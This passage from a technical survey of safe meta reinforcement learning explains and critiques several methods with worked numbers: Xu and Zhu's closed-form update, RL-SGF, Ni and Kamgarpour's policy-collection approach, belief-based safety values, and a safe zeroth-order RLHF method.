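Ni and Kamgarpour later tested the update rule on a small gridworld as a baseline for their own method. It stayed within the cost limit on all ten test tasks, but its regret, the reward lost during learning relative to an agent that uses the best policy from the start, was at least about twice that of their method. All the algorithms started from the same feasible policy, so the comparison tests Xu and Zhu's updates but not their meta-training.

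The formula makes the method faster to compute. Xu and Zhu report that it takes up to 70% less time per training iteration and up to 50% less time in testing than the baselines. The training figure doesn't account for how many iterations each method needs.

For a physical robot, collecting episodes usually takes longer than computing an update, and a faster formula does not reduce the number of episodes. Li and colleagues object that optimisation-based methods in general, including this one, need fresh data from the current policy and represent the agent's uncertainty about its task only indirectly, in the policy's parameters. They also object to the amount of computation that inner-loop optimisation requires, and Xu and Zhu's formula mainly addresses this objection.

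Xu and Zhu accepted part of this criticism in their 2024 paper. They wrote that methods with a learned adaptation network usually perform better when tasks are varied and data are very scarce, because the network only has to identify the task. Optimisation-based methods do better on tasks outside the training distribution, because their update rule can improve a policy from any starting point. For the 2025 method, this advantage applies more to reward than to safety, because the meta-policy may not be feasible on an unfamiliar task, and the update problem may then have no solution.

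### Masking unsafe actions when tasks arrive in sequence

Xu and Zhu also worked with Zhenyuan Yuan on *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning*, which uses a mask to make risky actions less likely. The method is for a robot that meets tasks one after another and has no separate training phase. If the policy takes a risky action 10% of the time and the mask multiplies that action's weight by 0.01, its probability after rescaling is about 0.1%. The mask lowers the probability regardless of the action's reward, whereas the closed-form update lets the agent take the action as often as its cost limit allows.

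A mask can protect the agent from the first step of the first task, before any meta-learning has taken place, but only if the program can already identify which actions are unsafe in which states. The mask also leaves a small probability of unsafe actions, and the risk accumulates over long episodes. At 0.1% per step, an agent has a 63% chance of taking at least one unsafe action in 1,000 steps, so the "sufficiently small value" has to depend on the length of the task.

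The method also assumes that each task depends on the one before it, as when a delivery robot usually goes from the loading bay to the lift. An average over all past tasks, such as Meta-SRL's starting policy, ignores this pattern. Yuan, Xu and Zhu instead learn a rule that uses the latest task to choose the next starting point. They train it with an off-policy algorithm, which can reuse stored experience and so needs fewer tasks. They compare the method with Meta-SRL and with variants of two other algorithms on Frozen Lake, Acrobot, Half-Cheetah and Hopper.

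## 2025 to 2026: safety when costs must be estimated on the new task

Ni and Kamgarpour's objections to Meta-CPO and to Xu and Zhu's closed-form update concern the policies an agent runs while still estimating costs on a new task. Their method, presented at ICML 2026, keeps those policies feasible with high probability but may need a great many episodes to do so.

### How many episodes a safe decision takes

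Suppose the cost limit is 10 and an agent runs its policy for 20 episodes. The measured costs have a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 8. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the expected cost is about 12, so the policy's expected cost may still exceed the limit. If the mean and standard deviation stay the same, the agent needs about 174 episodes to bring the bound below 10.

The number of episodes needed grows with the inverse square of the margin. With a mean cost of 9.5, the agent would need about 690 episodes. The policies with the highest reward often have costs close to the limit, which makes them the hardest to confirm as safe.

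A 95% bound also fails one time in 20, so at least one failure becomes more likely with each update. For a 95% chance that 15 bounds all hold, each one may fail only about once in 300 times. That takes about 470 episodes per update, or 7,000 over 15 updates. The MAML experiments used 20 or 40 per update.

All these figures are for the policy that collected the episodes. Figures for the next policy must also allow for how much the update can change the cost.

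### Gradient steps with a chosen probability of safety

Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, present a single-task gradient method that takes sampling error into account. They call it RL-SGF, short for Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Gradient Flow. Let g and b again be the gradients of reward and cost, c the excess over the limit (negative for a feasible policy), and x the change in the policy's parameters. RL-SGF chooses the step that solves

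$$\max_x\ g^{\top}x-\frac{1}{2h}\|x\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha h\,c+b^{\top}x+\frac{1}{2h}\|x\|^2\le 0$$

where h is a step size and αh is the share of the safety margin that one update may use.

The linear term $b^{\top}x$ predicts the change in cost, and the quadratic term allows for its error. If $L_C$ limits how fast the cost gradient can change, the true cost differs from the linear prediction by at most $L_C\|x\|^2/2$. RL-SGF requires h to be below $1/L_C$, which makes the quadratic term larger than this bound. Mestres and colleagues describe $L_C$ as a limit on the slope of the cost, but the argument needs a limit on how fast the slope changes. With exact values of g, b and c, a feasible policy therefore always leads to another feasible policy.

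The solution can be written as

$$x=\frac{h}{1+u}\,(g-u\,b),\qquad u=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\|g+b\|}{\sqrt{\|b\|^2-2\alpha c}}-1\right)$$

This looks like a Lagrangian update with u as the multiplier on cost, except that RL-SGF computes u from scratch for each update and a larger u also shortens the step.

In the one-parameter example used for Meta-CPO, the reward gradient is 3, the cost gradient is 4, the cost is 9 and the limit is 10. CPO's step of 0.25 would raise the cost exactly to the limit. With α = 1 and h = 0.1, RL-SGF moves the parameter by 0.024, and the cost rises to about 9.1. Each later update can use at most a tenth of the remaining margin, so the cost approaches 10 without reaching it. After ten updates, at least 35% of the original margin is left.

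RL-SGF can also recover from a small violation. If the cost in the example is 11, the next step lowers it to about 10.9. If the cost exceeds the limit by more than $\|b\|^2/2\alpha$, which is 8 here, the problem has no solution.

### The number of episodes RL-SGF needs

The agent replaces g, b and c with averages over N episodes. Suppose the measured excess $\hat c$ is negative, so that the current policy appears to be feasible. Mestres and colleagues prove that the next policy is feasible with probability at least 1 − 2δ if

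$$N>\max\left\{\frac{2\tilde\sigma^2\ln(1/\delta)}{M^2},\ \frac{2p\,\bar\sigma^2\ln(p/\delta)}{M^2}\right\},\qquad M=\frac{(1-\alpha h)\,|\hat c|+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac1h-L_C\right)\|x\|^2}{1+\|x\|}$$

Here p is the number of policy parameters, $\tilde\sigma$ is the largest possible discounted cost of an episode, and $\bar\sigma$ limits the size of each component of the gradient estimate.

M is the estimation error the step can tolerate. Its numerator is the slack left after the step. An error in the measured cost reduces this slack directly, while an error in the cost gradient is multiplied by the step length ‖x‖, so the denominator is 1 + ‖x‖. If neither error exceeds M, the next policy is feasible.

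M depends on the N episodes, so the agent checks the condition after collecting a batch. If N is too small, it collects more episodes with its current policy, which takes time but does not require trying a new policy. The stated probability applies to a single check, so an agent that checks repeatedly would need a smaller δ.

The bound requires far more episodes than Mestres and colleagues used. They tested RL-SGF on a point moving to a target among five obstacles, with episodes of 51 steps and a discount factor of 0.98. The largest possible margin in that task is about 0.32, and αh was 0.5. For a short step and 95% confidence, the condition on the measured cost alone requires nearly 300,000 episodes per update, while the experiment used 100. The number of episodes required by the condition on the gradient also grows with the number of parameters, which was 800.

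Mestres and colleagues also tested a robot that steers like a small two-wheeled vehicle, using 200 episodes per update. The point started from a policy designed to steer away from obstacles, while the robot started from a random policy that was usually unsafe. The table gives averages over five runs. The return is the average over the last 100 updates, and the share of safe policies is based on measured costs.

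| Method | Point: safe policies | Point: return | Robot: safe policies | Robot: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian, multiplier starts at 0 | 26.68% | −52.99 | 2.17% | −60.54 |
| Lagrangian, multiplier starts at 4 | 85.37% | −55.53 | 83.28% | −60.66 |
| CPO | 99.88% | −41.33 | 99.72% | −61.52 |
| RL-SGF | 99.96% | −39.95 | 99.83% | −48.01 |

RL-SGF was hardly safer than CPO. On the point task, the difference was about one policy in a run of 1,500 updates. RL-SGF's return was slightly higher than CPO's for the point and much higher for the robot. Even with 10 episodes per update, fewer than 0.4% of RL-SGF's policies on the point task exceeded the limit, and with 400 episodes none did. Mestres and colleagues take this as a sign that their bound may be conservative.

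The limit in these experiments was also loose. By the paper's formula, a policy that meets the limit on the point task may still collide in up to half of its episodes, and for the robot the formula gives no useful bound on collisions. However, the plotted paths of the trained point do avoid the obstacles.

RL-SGF does not use meta-learning. Its 1,500 updates of 100 episodes each total 150,000 episodes, far more than a robot could run in a new building. A meta-policy that is feasible on every task would give it a safe start, but it would still need 100 episodes per update.

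### Preparing policies in simulation

In Ni and Kamgarpour's method, an agent learns a collection of policies in simulation and then finds out which one suits the new task. Training can use gradient methods such as CPO or CRPO to produce the policies, but adaptation does not estimate gradients or take gradient steps. The method extends Policy Collection–Elimination, which Ye and colleagues developed in 2023 for tasks without cost limits.

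Training starts by sampling a large number of tasks and reducing them to a small set of representatives. The program measures the distance between two tasks by their largest difference in any component: the reward or cost of any action, the distribution of starting states, or the probabilities of moving from one state to another. It picks as a representative the task with the most other tasks within distance ε, removes those tasks, and repeats this until almost none are left.

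For each representative task, the program then learns a near-optimal policy, which may exceed the cost limit by up to ε. It also learns a single policy, $\pi_s$, with a safety margin of at least ξ on every representative task. It records the expected reward and safety margin of both policies on each representative task and uses these values as predictions for the new task.

The predictions are useful because a policy's results change little between similar tasks. If two tasks are within a distance ε, the expected return and the expected cost of any policy differ between them by at most Lε, where

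$$L=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The multiplier L is 190 for γ = 0.9 and 19,900 for γ = 0.99, so small differences between tasks matter much more over long horizons.

Ni and Kamgarpour assume that $\pi_s$ exists and call this the simultaneous Slater's condition. They say it would hold in autonomous driving if one policy avoided all collisions on every task. The proof also requires the tasks to be covered finely enough that (8L + 18)ε ≤ ξ. With γ = 0.9 and a margin of 1, ε can be at most 0.00065, so the probability of any transition may differ by no more than 0.065 percentage points between the new task and the nearest representative.

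### Shifting from the safe policy to a better one

On the new task, the agent picks the stored policy with the highest predicted reward as its candidate. Because this candidate may be infeasible on the task, the agent mixes it with $\pi_s$. At the start of each episode, it chooses the candidate with probability w or $\pi_s$ with probability 1 − w, and follows the chosen policy until the episode ends. The weight w starts at 0.

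Because the agent never switches policies mid-episode, the expected cost of the mixture is exactly the weighted average of the two policies' expected costs. Predicting it requires no surrogate or trust region. The same holds for reward, so we can use the recorded values to predict both for every w.

After each episode, the agent compares the average return and the average cost since the last change of w with these predictions. It discards the candidate if either average is off by at least

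$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4K/\delta)}{n(1-\gamma)^2}}+\varepsilon(L+1)$$

where n is the number of episodes since the last change and K is the total number planned. The square root allows for sampling error, and the other term for the difference between the new task and the nearest representative. The agent then takes the next-best stored policy as its candidate and goes back to w = 0.

If the candidate passes every comparison for

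$$n\approx\frac{32\ln(4K/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^2v^2}$$

episodes, the agent raises w. Here v is the predicted margin of the current mixture. At this point, apart from terms in ε, the mixture's true margin must be at least half of v.

The first increase has to allow for a candidate with the highest possible cost, because the agent hasn't run it yet. The new weight is therefore small. Leaving out the terms in ε, it is

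$$w_1=\frac{v_s}{v_s+2/(1-\gamma)}$$

where $v_s$ is the predicted margin of $\pi_s$. For $v_s$ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is about 5%.

Later increases in w can use what the agent has learned from the mixture. Suppose $v_s$ is 1, w is 0.10, and the candidate's predicted margin is 0, so the mixture's is 0.9. After the comparisons, the mixture's true margin is at least 0.45 and that of $\pi_s$ is at most 1.5. Running the candidate in 10% of episodes therefore lowers the margin by at most 1.05. Raising w to 0.143 increases this reduction by 43%, or at most 0.45, so the mixture's true margin stays at or above 0.

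The same calculation applies at every stage, and each increase multiplies the odds of running the candidate by 1.5. In the example, w passes 50% after nine increases and 90% after 14. w stops rising when the share of episodes still using $\pi_s$ is on the order of ε.

The waiting times are long, though. With γ = 0.9, $v_s$ = 1, K = 10 million and δ = 0.001, the agent runs only $\pi_s$ for about 78,000 episodes before it tries the candidate. If the candidate's predicted margin is 0, w takes about 1.2 million episodes to pass 0.5. At w = 0.9 the mixture's margin is a tenth of its starting value, so the next increase takes 100 times as many episodes as the first. These numbers are much larger than the 174 in the earlier example mainly because the proof allows for the widest possible spread of costs, whereas the example used a measured standard deviation.

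A mixture is also less safe than it may seem. If $\pi_s$ has an expected cost of 2, the candidate has an expected cost of 30 and the limit is 10, then a mixture with w = 0.25 has an expected cost of 9 and is feasible. But in a quarter of the episodes, the agent runs the candidate, whose expected cost is three times the limit. The definition of anytime safety allows this because the expected cost includes the random choice of policy at the start of the episode.

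### What Ni and Kamgarpour prove

The theorem depends on how many representative tasks are needed. Let 𝒞 be the smallest number of tasks such that a new task lies within ε of at least one of them with probability 1 − δ. Under the assumptions above, every policy that the agent runs on the new task is feasible with probability at least

$$1-26\delta-9\delta\ln\mathcal{C}$$

With the same probability, the total reward lost over K episodes, compared with running the best feasible policy from the start, is at most of the order of

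$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathcal{C}K}}{(1-\gamma)^2\xi}+\frac{\varepsilon K}{(1-\gamma)^3\xi}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The loss per episode in the first term shrinks as K grows. The second term is a constant loss per episode, and it remains because the stored policies are only close to optimal for the new task. More episodes don't help with it, but a finer set of representatives does.

Like Xu and Zhu's, the safety proof is by induction. The agent starts with $\pi_s$, and the rule for raising w ensures that if the current mixture is feasible, the next one is too. But each step uses averages over episodes, with an allowance for their error, instead of known advantages.

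The probability in the theorem covers the choice of the test task as well as sampling error. An unusual task may be far from every representative, in which case the guarantee does not apply to it. For δ = 0.001 and 𝒞 = 10, the total probability of failure is about 5%. With these values, training begins with a sample of 48 million simulated tasks and doubles it until the estimated coverage is accurate enough. Ni and Kamgarpour consider this acceptable because simulated tasks are easy to generate.

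To find a feasible policy within about ε of the optimum while exploring safely, the agent needs a number of steps on the new task of the order of

$$\frac{\mathcal{C}}{\xi^2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^5}$$

where 𝒞 now counts the representatives needed at the finer distance ξε(1−γ)³. The best earlier method that learns a model of a single task and explores safely has the factor |S|²|A|/(1−γ) in place of 𝒞, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Meta-learning therefore helps when the tasks need few representatives compared with the size of each task.

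For 49 states, four actions and γ = 0.9, the factor for the single-task method is about 96,000. With ξ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the representatives must be within 0.0001 of the tasks they stand for. If the tasks differ in one property that varies evenly between 0 and 1, and the distance between tasks equals the difference in that property, about 5,000 representatives are enough. Two such properties require about 25 million, which eliminates the advantage over the single-task method. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that training offers little benefit when tasks vary evenly in many dimensions. Training helps most when nearly all tasks are close to a typical one.

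They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. They construct a family of tasks in which a branching path leads to many gates, and the tasks differ only in a transition probability behind one of the gates. An agent has to test the gates to learn which task it is in. Any algorithm that reliably returns a feasible, near-optimal policy for such a family needs at least as many samples as their method, apart from logarithmic factors.

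This lower bound applies even to an algorithm that may violate the limit while learning and can sample any state and action directly. Safe exploration therefore requires almost no extra samples on the hardest families. The bound does not rule out faster methods for families with more helpful structure, and Ni and Kamgarpour suggest such methods as future work.

Both bounds grow as the common margin ξ shrinks. Halving ξ quadruples the number of samples, and 𝒞 also increases because the representatives have to be closer together.

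An agent that chooses among stored policies can also do no better than the most suitable mixture of them. If the new task differs from all the representatives, the agent may discard every candidate. The published procedure doesn't specify what happens then, but running $\pi_s$ would be the natural choice.

### The gridworld experiment

Ni and Kamgarpour tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid. The agent earns a reward of 10 per step once it reaches the goal, and incurs a cost of 10 when it enters an unsafe square in the third or fifth column. The discount factor is 0.9 and the limit on expected discounted cost is 1.5. Entering an unsafe square at step 10 adds about 3.5 to the discounted cost, so a policy could do that once in 43% of its episodes and still stay within the limit.

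The tasks differ only in how often a random move replaces the intended one. This noise level varies around 0.3 and never exceeds 0.5. When it is low, the best route is a short one up the fourth column, between the unsafe squares, but at higher levels the agent does better going around the edge of the grid.

They used the best policy for a noise level of 0.5 as $\pi_s$, because in this grid a policy that is feasible at the highest noise level is also feasible at every lower one. Since the grid is known exactly during training, they could compute the optimal policies by linear programming.

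The baselines were Xu and Zhu's update rule and two methods without meta-learning: DOPE+, which learns a model of the task, and LB-SGD, Ni and Kamgarpour's 2023 gradient method. All four methods, including the new one, started from the same feasible policy and kept their costs within the limit on ten randomly drawn test tasks. The new method's regret was about half that of the best baseline.

The methods did not differ in safety here, so the experiment mainly shows that stored policies speed up learning. It is also an easy case for storing policies, because only one property varied and a safe policy was simple to find. Even so, the theorem's condition on ε would be hard to meet. After rescaling the costs to the theorem's range, the largest possible margin is 0.15, and covering just the noise levels from 0.25 to 0.35 would take nearly 400 representatives. The method remains untested with neural-network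 policies and continuous control.

### Judging safety from what the agent believes

The methods so far assess whether a policy is safe on average over episodes. In September 2026, Li and colleagues instead asked how safe an action is, given the agent's current state and its belief about which task it is in. This belief is a set of probabilities, one for each possible task, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule after every observation.

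Suppose a robot has to pass a square with a hole on one side, and both sides are equally likely. It has a 50% chance of passing safely on the left. If a sensor that is 90% accurate indicates that the hole is on the right, that chance rises to 90%, and a second reading that agrees raises it to almost 99%. The robot hasn't moved, so a measure of safety that depends only on position can't reflect this change, or the benefit of looking before moving.

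Li and colleagues define the safety value Q(x, b, a) as the highest probability of never entering an unsafe state after taking action a in state x with belief b. It satisfies

$$Q(x,b,a)=g(x)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'}Q(x',b',a')\right]$$

where g(x) is 1 in a safe state and 0 in an unsafe one, and x′ and b′ are the next state and the updated belief. Observations that would make later actions safer raise the value of the action that leads to them, so the agent has a reason to gather information for the sake of safety.

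This equation doesn't determine Q, because a function that is zero everywhere also satisfies it. Li and colleagues therefore add a discount factor $\gamma_h$:

$$Q(x,b,a)=(1-\gamma_h)\,g(x)+\gamma_h\,g(x)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'}Q(x',b',a')\right]$$

This version has exactly one solution, which is the probability of staying safe in an episode that ends after each step with probability $1-\gamma_h$. The discount makes distant dangers count for less, so at $\gamma_h$ = 0.99, an agent that is certain to crash at step 300 still has a safety value of about 0.95.

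The practical algorithm uses neural networks. An encoder turns the agent's recent experience into an approximate belief, one policy pursues reward, and another maximises the safety value. Before each step, a safety critic estimates the safety value of the reward policy's proposed action. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent takes the safety policy's action instead. All the networks stay fixed on a new task, so the agent adapts only by updating its belief after each step.

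Li and colleagues tested this on two versions of the Half-Cheetah problem. In one, the cheetah had to run forward or backward as fast as it could without exceeding a speed of 6. In the other, it had to match an unknown target speed between 0 and 3 without exceeding 1.5, so about half the tasks rewarded speeds that the constraint ruled out. The second version had 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks.

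They compared the algorithm with PEARL, a standard meta-learning method that also infers the task from experience, and with a version of PEARL that has a Lagrangian cost constraint. PEARL earned high returns but often exceeded the speed limit. The Lagrangian version had fewer violations, but its violation rate was still well above zero. The new algorithm had almost no violations and earned competitive returns. All results are averages over three random seeds.

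The theory assumes an exact belief and exact safety values, so it gives no guarantee for the neural networks. The algorithm also simplifies the belief by passing the critic only one guess about the task at each step, sampled from the encoder's distribution, so the critic gets no direct information about how uncertain the agent is. The agent also takes the safety policy's action even when that action falls below the threshold. The results are good evidence for the approach on these tasks, but there is no bound on the number of violations comparable to the bounds Ni and Kamgarpour prove for expected cost.

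### A gradient method that also protects its test policies

Gradient methods gained a stronger guarantee in November 2026, though again for a single task. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study language models that learn from people's judgments to give more helpful responses while keeping them harmless enough. The program receives only an evaluator's preference between two responses, or a judgment of whether a response is acceptable, and never a numerical reward or cost.

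Their method, ZO-LBPG, estimates gradients by changing the policy's parameters slightly in many random directions and having evaluators compare the results with those of the current policy. People also see the responses these changed policies produce, which creates a safety problem that RL-SGF doesn't have. Chen and colleagues therefore require the changed policies to be feasible too.

The objective adds a logarithmic barrier to the expected reward:

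$$J_R(\theta)+\eta\sum_i\ln v_i(\theta)$$

where $v_i$ is the safety margin for constraint i and η sets the strength of the barrier. The gradient of each barrier term is η times the gradient of the margin, divided by the margin. With η = 0.1, a margin of 1 gives the safety gradient a weight of 0.1, and a margin of 0.01 gives it a weight of 10. The closer the policy comes to a limit, the harder the update pushes it away.

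Dividing by the margin also magnifies estimation errors near the limit. Chen and colleagues replace each margin with a lower confidence bound, which makes the push stronger than necessary. They also choose the step size so that no update can use more than half of any margin. To reduce noise, they generate each pair of responses from the same random seed, so that any difference between the two comes from the policies.

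With high probability, every policy in the run is then feasible, including the test policies. The guarantee requires a starting policy with a known positive margin and a condition that rules out dead ends near the limit. To come within about ε of the optimum, the method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^6$ responses and $1/\varepsilon^8$ judgments, plus terms that grow with the number of parameters. Halving ε multiplies the leading terms by 64 and 256, respectively. In Ni and Kamgarpour's bound, it only quadruples the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$, although the number of representatives also grows.

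In a synthetic problem with six states and three constraints, ZO-LBPG kept every policy feasible over 2,000 updates and ten seeds. A Lagrangian-type method earned more reward, but about two thirds of its policies were infeasible. Chen and colleagues then trained eight parameters added to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with simulated evaluators. ZO-LBPG raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74 without any measured violation. The Lagrangian-type method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies were infeasible. Its feasible policies alone averaged 2.86, so ZO-LBPG's caution reduced helpfulness.

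Each run with the language model used about 157 million simulated judgments to adjust those eight parameters. Human evaluators could not supply that many, and a robot could not collect episodes on that scale. Meta-learning could provide the feasible starting point that ZO-LBPG needs and perhaps shorten the run, but Chen and colleagues do not combine the two methods.
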